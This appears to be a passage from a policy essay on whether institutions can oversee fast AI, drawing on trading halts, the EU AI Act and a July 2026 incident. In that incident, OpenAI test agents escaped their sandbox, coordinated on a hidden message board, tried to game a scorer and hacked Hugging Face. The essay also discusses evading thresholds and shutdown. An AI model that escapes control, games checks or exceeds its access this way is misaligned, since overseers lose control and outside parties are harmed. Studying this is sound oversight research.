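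The SEC first proposed that firms report in real time, but the final rule gives them until eight o'clock the next morning. Regulators can therefore use even the finished trail only to explain a crash after it happens, not to stop it.

US prosecutors took until April 2015, almost five years after the crash, to charge Navinder Singh Sarao with manipulating the market on that day and others. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to post large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think more people wanted to sell. At times on 6 May, his orders made up a fifth or more of visible offers to sell E-minis. The agencies' 2010 report did not identify him. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

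An automatic halt can work even if no one knows about a person like Sarao. But it doesn't punish him or stop him from carrying on the next day, as Sarao did. Halts limit the damage from a single episode, while deterrence still depends on investigators and courts.

### Knight Capital and 24 August 2015

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, mistakenly turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted how many shares the program had already traded. The server therefore kept sending orders for customers whose requests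 it had already filled.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Meanwhile, the technology team looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

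The new halts for individual stocks helped a little. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that they had stopped trading in some of the affected stocks, according to CMS's *Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). But the halts responded only to prices, and no price band will stop a company from ruining itself at fairly ordinary prices. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC counted just 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

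A different rule should have prevented it. Since July 2011 the SEC had required brokers to have controls that would block orders beyond a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, and its chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed this. The SEC later found that the reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

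The failure at Knight partly supports step 1, because the people watching could not act in time. It does not support the idea that the overseer must be as clever as the system, because a program that compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered would have caught the error almost at once. The main weakness was that the regulator had left each firm to build its own automatic stop and judge whether it was good enough. An AI company that certifies its own shutdown mechanism would be in much the same position as Knight. The Chicago exchange, by contrast, ran its pause itself, without needing any trading firm to cooperate.

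On 24 August 2015 there were too many halts. US stocks fell sharply at the opening, and the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of stocks. The other 80% of such products had no pauses.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, other safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the stocks in the funds' baskets. Without those prices, traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth, so they backed away, and the fund's price fell until it hit the band. The safeguards that delayed the stocks had therefore helped to trigger the safeguard on the fund. The delays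 cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks was also extremely volatile, even though all of those stocks had opened on time.

The exchanges later revised the rules for reopening a stock after a pause. One set of changes, Amendment 12, was expected to reduce repeated pauses in the same stock or fund, according to a commentary on Markets Media. People corrected the automatic halts, but only after the halts had malfunctioned in live trading. The SEC staff took four months to publish its study of that day, according to the National Law Review's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2016). That delay was tolerable because the market survived the faulty halts.

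### A system that plans around the rule

Trading halts work well partly because anyone who wants to trade a listed US stock has to use a market that obeys the price bands. An AI system that writes software or does research doesn't have to pass through any comparable point unless its developer builds one, for example by sending all its outgoing messages through a single gateway. A system trying to avoid a halt would look for another route, such as a second network, a copy on someone else's machine, or a person willing to pass on an instruction. In 2010 nobody was trying to escape the Chicago pause, but by the time it began, the crash had already spread to New York through traders who bought futures and sold stocks.

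It also helps that a crash is easy to measure. A price is a single number, and a fall of several per cent within minutes is a bad sign whatever the cause. But anyone who knows the threshold can stay inside it. Suppose a program pushes a stock down by 1% every minute. The price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well within a 5% band, yet after an hour the stock has lost about 45% of its value (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). Regulators could add a second band based on the past hour, but the program could stay within that one too by pushing the price down more slowly.

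Human traders also plan around thresholds. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after 7%. On both days that the rule paused trading, the market reopened and its loss quickly reached 7%, apparently because investors rushed to sell before it closed. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

Most of what people fear from a superintelligence can't be measured directly, such as how deceptive a research result is or how much influence a system has gained over the people who run it. This condition would therefore probably fail first. A regulator would have to substitute something measurable, such as spending, computing power or messages sent, and a capable system could do harm while keeping that measure low.

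A cap on quantity would work better than a band around a price. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to its order router, the limit would have stopped the trades without anyone having to decide whether they were mistakes. A planning system that stayed below such a cap would still be limited by it. Its best way to evade the cap would be to spread its activity over many seemingly unrelated accounts, so the regulator would again need a chokepoint where it could add up the activity across accounts.

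Stopping also does little harm on a stock exchange. The shares still exist after a five-minute pause, and most investors barely notice, so exchanges can use a sensitive trigger and tolerate many false alarms. Stopping an AI system that was running a power grid or a hospital's drug supply would do far more harm, so its operators would want a high threshold and a way to override the halt. A system that aimed to avoid shutdown could increase that harm by becoming difficult to do without.

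### AI trading agents

Financial authorities have begun to ask whether the present halts will be enough for AI agents. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that AI trading agents might collude without being detected, or make price swings worse. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

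The Bank of England became more concerned in 2026. In April it was running simulations to test whether AI agents might "herd", or all trade the same way at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Seers (2026) reported that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were adequate, but in a June speech to central bankers in Portugal, its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, described possible gaps. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does. She asked whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

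Breeden left that question open, and the danger is not yet acute. She cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she said this could change quickly. Existing price bands already cover AI agents, since they apply regardless of who or what sent an order. A switch that stopped only faulty AI models would be harder to build, because the exchange would have to know which orders came from which model. A switch that stopped everyone would avoid that problem, but it would also halt traders whose systems were working properly.

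By November, officials in both Britain and the United States were warning about AI in financial markets. Hall said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was worried about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The danger there would be a correlated failure, in which many firms go wrong together because they share a weakness. A market-wide halt suits this kind of failure fairly well because it stops all the firms at once.

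Barr also warned that AI agents could withdraw customers' deposits faster than a bank can respond. A halt would work less well on withdrawals than on trading. People need their deposits to pay rent and wages, and news that one bank had stopped withdrawals might start runs on others.

Breeden said the Bank's simulations could also explore building public policy goals into the trading agents' own objectives. Such an agent might refrain from selling into a panic even when no rule stopped it. But an exchange can test a price band with simple arithmetic, whereas a regulator would have to establish that the agent really had those goals and would keep them under stress. Breeden warned that agents' objectives might drift from the ones they started with.

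## The EU AI Act and the time it takes to make law

US exchanges can now pause a stock within seconds, but regulators took two years after the flash crash to approve the rule that lets them do it. The European Union's AI Act took longer, and AI changed a great deal while politicians negotiated it. People who think law cannot keep up with AI often cite the Act as an example.

### From proposal to enforcement

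The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, for example those that screen job applicants or help judges assess evidence.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly because the model behind it had no particular intended use. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that lawmakers added these rules so late that they remained rather vague. The EU filled in the details with a voluntary code of practice, which took nine months and more than a thousand participants to write. It appeared in July 2025, almost a year after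 the Act entered into force.

The main dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*:

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, adopts its position | 19 |
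| 9 December 2023 | The Council and the European Parliament reach a deal | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems built into products | 87 |

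The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law to postpone them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the postponement largely to delays in the technical standards that are supposed to tell companies how to comply. The Commission had requested these from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023.

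The postponement law took only about eight months to pass. It also banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. Earlier in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok had generated thousands of nude images of people, including children, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). So the EU can legislate within a year when the harm is obvious and a suitable bill is already under negotiation.

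In December 2026, the Act is only partly in operation. The Commission's AI Office can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, inspect the models, order companies to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities are supposed to enforce many of the other rules, but several countries have yet to appoint them, according to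 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Thirty-nine months of AI progress

The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found for roughly that period, 39 months contain 5.6 doublings, or a 48-fold increase. At METR's November 2026 estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same period would contain almost 11 doublings, or an increase of about 1,800-fold.

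Judging by these figures, a law that describes particular AI abilities, or relies on a proxy such as a threshold of training compute, may be badly out of date by the time it applies. Other provisions age much more slowly, and drafters have some choice about which kind they write. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, makes as much sense for a model that can do ten-hour tasks as for one that can do ten-minute tasks.

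The result also depends on which law and which end date one counts. The Commission could not fine a provider of a general-purpose model until 63 months after the proposal, which makes the EU look slower. But the postponement law took about eight months, or just over two doublings at the 2026 rate. The figure of 11 applies to the next AI law only if that law takes as long as the first. It may take less time, because the EU now has an office, definitions and procedures that it can amend.

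### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written extensively about the "pacing problem", the gap between new technologies and the law that governs them. He says the gap has grown because legislators write many laws as if technology will stay roughly the same, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have become slower.

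The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Faster lawmaking would help with Marchant's problem but could make Collingridge's worse. If the EU had adopted the Commission's proposal within a year, the Act would have had no proper rules for the models behind ChatGPT. The slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to notice what they had missed. They still finished before AI agents became common, so the Act has a similar gap for agents.

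An AI regulator that could draft a good statute overnight would remove much of the delay, but it would not know how a new technology would affect society unless it could also forecast those effects far better than people can. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The AI Act follows this advice in places. For example, the Commission can update the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold without a whole new law.

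### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

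Gardhouse and colleagues find that this duty fits AI agents badly. It depends on an overseer following what the system is doing in real time, which is difficult when an agent works faster than people do and delegates to other agents. An automatic emergency switch works only if someone anticipated the dangerous event. And an agent that has taken irreversible actions may have no safe state to return to.

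Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, making one payment every two seconds, and a fault makes it send money to the wrong accounts. A supervisor needs 90 seconds to notice, work out what is happening and press the stop button. The button works perfectly, but 45 payments have already gone. If the bank held every payment for an hour, the same supervisor could cancel all of them. The duty is therefore easier to meet when designers slow down an agent's effects, even without slowing its thinking. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that close oversight is expensive and removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

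Their objection to emergency switches seems too strong when applied to simple caps, like the one Knight Capital failed to connect to its order router, but it holds for dangers that a simple number can't measure.

The duty also has weaknesses unrelated to speed. The provider must design and explain the oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the business using the system has no clear obligation to carry them out. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not know enough about it to design good oversight. Many agents also fall outside the duty, because it covers only high-risk systems and it is often hard to tell which systems those are. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

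All of this is legal analysis, because Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and no authority has yet tried to enforce it against an agent. The Commission proposed the duty in 2021, more than six and a half years before that date.

### Searching for gaps in the rules

A capable AI system could also make the delay worse by looking for gaps in the law. Statutes are public, so a system that understood one well could test millions of actions against it. It could then choose an action that was legal but had much the same effect as a forbidden one. When legislators closed that gap, the system would look for another.

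This argument depends on a difference in speed. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) write in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an AI system can make a change in days that would take an organisation months, whereas legislation and social norms change over weeks, months or years. Suppose a system finds one new gap in the law each week and legislators need 250 days to close each one, about as long as the EU's postponement law took. Even if they work on all the gaps at once, about 36 will be open at any time (250 ÷ 7). If an AI regulator could close each gap in one day, there would usually be none open.

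This is a fairly strong argument for some kind of machine regulator, but rules that changed every day would create other problems. People and companies have to know the law to obey it. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that rules work only while the people subject to them accept them as legitimate, and that this acceptance weakens when nobody consults the public on important decisions. An AI that rewrote the law daily would have little time to consult the public.

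Trivedi and colleagues also expect institutions to respond when they are exploited. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other parties' behaviour, the more reason those parties have to change it, which makes the exploit "self-undermining". Financial regulators, for instance, have repeatedly changed their rules in response to trading algorithms. But a strong reason to respond does not make a legislature faster, and institutions cannot respond to a gap they haven't noticed.

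Legislators can also leave fewer gaps by writing broader rules. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in their tax law, which lets the authorities disregard a scheme that obeys the letter of the law if its main purpose is to avoid tax. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is similarly broad, since it applies however the harm comes about. The code of practice is broad too, letting companies choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate", but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this invites conflicting interpretations and makes enforcement harder. Even with anti-avoidance rules, companies still avoid a great deal of tax.

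The Act may already have a large gap that people could find without AI. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. According to lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Act does not cover such tests because of the research exemption.

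The exemption cannot cover all of development, because a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is still building will count among the most advanced. The AI Office is also asking providers whether their models can break out of the environments they run in. But if the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest when a developer could still pause the system and examine it.

### Agencies that already have powers

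A government can use an existing law much faster than it can pass a new one. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported that month. California could impose the ban without a new law because driverless cars already needed the state's permission to operate.

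In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The department said Cruise had not shown it the full video at first, so even an agency with strong powers may have to wait for the facts.

The EU's experience also suggests that standing powers help. Before its powers began in August 2026, the EU had sought access to one Anthropic model for months, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider now risks a fine just for refusing to answer. But a request for information is only a first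 step, and in late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

California had several advantages over the AI Office. Waymo's mistakes happened on public roads, where the police could see them, and the company could do what the state ordered. Waymo also needed permission in advance, whereas the AI Act generally lets companies assess their own systems and put them on the market without official approval. California could withdraw part of that permission, but the AI Office has to build a case.

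The AI Office has few staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team. Gardhouse and colleagues put its basic pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 for senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies. Low pay is much easier to fix than slow legislation, and part of what looks like a limit of human institutions is a small budget.

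Standing powers therefore address the pacing problem well, but they are a weaker answer to step 1 of the case for a machine regulator, which concerns a system already in operation. At the fiftyfold speed assumed earlier, a superintelligence could do about three years of thinking in 22 days. An agency could use its powers to require automatic limits in advance, as the SEC did with price bands, but an order issued after an incident would often come too late.

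### Experiments that cannot be hurried

The gap between AI and institutions may also be smaller than it looks, because faster thinking does not shorten the waiting in a project, as the calculation with Amdahl's law showed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test.

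Luuk represents intelligence as a number *β* between 0 and 1, the probability that a researcher picks out the best available idea. The rest of the time the researcher picks at random, and a fraction *r* of all the ideas are productive. The chance that the next test is a productive one is then

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*.

Suppose a superintelligence has *β* = 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has *β* = 0.1. If one idea in ten is productive, their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence progresses 4.8 times faster. If one idea in a hundred is productive, it progresses 8.3 times faster. Its advantage never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, however rare productive ideas become.

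Luuk also simulated researchers who had to make a series of discoveries. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit, as it might in software.

The ceiling of nine follows largely from how Luuk set up the model. The value of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher is an assumption, and a lower value would raise the ceiling. More importantly, the model keeps the test time fixed, while a real superintelligence might invent a quicker test, replace some experiments with simulations, or run a thousand experiments at once. The model supports the claim that thinking alone cannot remove the delay, but it doesn't show that the delay would be as long as it is for human scientists.

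Luuk's most useful finding for regulators is that compulsory approvals reduce the advantage of working faster. Suppose a superintelligence would finish a project in 10 days and an ordinary team in 90, and both then have to wait 30 days for a permit. The superintelligence takes 40 days and the team 120, so its advantage falls from nine times to three. Slow permits hold back the fastest applicants most, in proportion, because the wait is a larger share of their total time. In Luuk's simulation of digital work, adding compulsory approvals reduced the same kind of advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8.

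But the argument is weakest for digital work, as Luuk acknowledges, and that is where AI progress has most clearly outpaced legislatures. Luuk suggests that designers "put physics in the loop" by making a digital system depend on a slower physical step, such as a person turning a key before an agent can use a powerful tool. A developer who left out the key would work faster than competitors who kept it, so a government that wanted such delays would probably have to require them.

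## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. This happened during a test, and OpenAI did not realise it until a week after the attack had ended. Legislatures are slow partly because so many people have to agree. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test without passing a law or persuading another party, but they did not know about the attack while it was happening.

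### A test that the agents tried to cheat

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how good the model is at breaking into computers, to choose suitable safeguards. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent receives vulnerable software and must write code that exploits the weakness. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It also switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to see what the models could really do. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it did release, also took part.

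According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some of these may have no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately, but they turned an internal software service into a message board, where they asked each other for help and shared ways around the sandbox. During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

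Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face believed that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already knew how to produce an answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a main cause, but agrees that most agents already had the right answer and thought the scorer would reject it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent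 had found its answer. The attack therefore could not have improved their scores.

Some of these agents objected to what the group was doing. One reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and took no part. Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Copies of a model can therefore disagree, at least after reading different messages, so a workforce of identical copies might still contain a dissenter to alert an inspector. But the refusals did not stop the attack, and dissent helps an inspector only if it reaches someone outside the group.

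### From the first signs to disclosure

In its technical report, OpenAI dates the agents' first message on the board to 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the board and the internet access. The leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant this was.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and found the agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

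The agents' activity overloaded the software service and took it down on 4 July. Responders discovered the next day that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

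Hugging Face found that the campaign against it ran from 9 to 13 July, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its network. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content they reached was a set of answers to cybersecurity challenges. Hugging Face's AI tools had connected several weak signals and detected an attack, but the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team at once. Staff cut the agents off on 13 July.

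Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

Meanwhile, the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. An alarm on 19 July led staff to start shutting down the test. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because its attacker had taken them. Willison recounts that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible for the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

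### How long each step took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first message on the agents' board | About 26 May: an OpenAI team notices the board | 2 weeks |
| 27 June: OpenAI traces an alarm to the agents | 19 July: OpenAI starts shutting down the test | 22 days |
| 11 July: agents first obtain Hugging Face's credentials | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts them off | About 2 days |
| 11 July: agents first obtain Hugging Face's credentials | 19 July: a new alarm at OpenAI | 8 days |
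| 19 July: the new alarm | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 1 day |
| 20 July: OpenAI makes the connection | 21 July: OpenAI discloses it | 1 day |
| 21 July: OpenAI's disclosure | Week of 24 August: Alabama issues a subpoena | About 5 weeks |

The longest delays were at the beginning and the end. Once OpenAI took the problem seriously, it worked out what had happened in only a day, although it was lucky that Hugging Face had already investigated.

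Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI the subpoena the week the company published its findings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. The EU's AI Office also sent its first formal requests for information that week. Five weeks may overstate the delay, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July and an investigation may have begun in private. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The two companies stopped the agents themselves, and no public authority is known to have helped.

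### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days. Most of the actions failed, and investigators had to pick out the few that mattered from records scattered across several systems. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face found it "impractical" to do this by hand.

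Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to go through the log, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials that the attacker had touched, in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A public investigator that relied on commercial AI might have the same trouble in an emergency, and would need either its own model or an agreement with the supplier.

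These investigations support part of the case for a machine regulator, because people needed AI to follow the attack quickly. But the AI only organised the evidence. Staff could check its timeline against the log, and they decided what to shut down and whom to tell. They could also understand the attack once they had the timeline. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents exploited familiar kinds of weakness, such as accounts with too many permissions, and a skilled human attacker might have found the same route.

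### Slow people or missing oversight

OpenAI had AI overseers that could have helped, but it had not switched them on for these tests. An AI overseer is an AI system that watches or judges another AI's work and reports on it, but has no authority of its own. OpenAI's overseers read a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before acting, and look for signs of cheating or sabotage. They monitored most of the company's internal coding agents and many of its training runs.

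OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. It also doesn't show how reliably they would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Other safeguards that OpenAI already used in its products also did well when it tried them after the incident. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions before they happen flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run. The standard instructions and software around its products could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

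The early failures had little to do with human speed. OpenAI first saw the message board almost eight weeks before the final shutdown. The staff who investigated on 27 June had enough time to find out what the agents were doing, but misjudged how serious it was. Knight Capital's staff also ignored their early warnings. A faster overseer would not have helped much if people had ignored its reports too.

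Speed mattered more once the attack was under way. Once the agents could run code on one part of Hugging Face's network, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of servers, according to Willison. OpenAI's alarm went off at 5:03 a.m. on Sunday 19 July in San Francisco, where the company is based. By 7:43 the agents had gained access to a store of 956 secrets and were reading them. The secrets included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and an agent that wanted to stay hidden might have tried to use them to silence the tool. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 10:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

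OpenAI has since set tighter limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alarms. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. If these rules had applied and the monitor had rated the alarm as severe, the runs would have stopped by about 6:03 on 19 July, well before the agents reached the secrets.

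People can therefore still oversee agents like these, provided an automatic system alerts them and they act on the alert. Faster agents would be much harder to oversee. If the agents had worked 50 times faster, a day's warning would have shrunk to 29 minutes, slightly less than OpenAI now gives its staff to assess an alarm. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

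Such shutdowns would resemble the automatic halts on stock exchanges, but they are harder to build because the computer has to classify an agent's reasoning and actions as dangerous or safe, not just compare two prices. Stopping a test is less disruptive than stopping a power grid, though, so OpenAI can tolerate quite a few false alarms.

OpenAI had full legal power over its models, but it still took some time to turn them all off. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family. Six days later it found and shut down another copy that had been running with little traffic. A system trying to avoid shutdown could take advantage of forgotten copies like that one.

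### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. A US bill to ban superintelligence cites the incident, but the White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

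Under the accord, each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", review them internally, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the results. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

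A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no penalty. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other". He also planned to appoint someone to oversee it. The text allows for the four steps to become law later, but on the same day senators blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

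It is doubtful whether the four steps would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee and strong controls, but it had not applied those controls to these tests. An external auditor might have noticed this if the company had let the auditor examine its research systems as well as its products. An auditor who only confirmed that the existing controls worked could have missed the gap, as Knight's own reviewers did.

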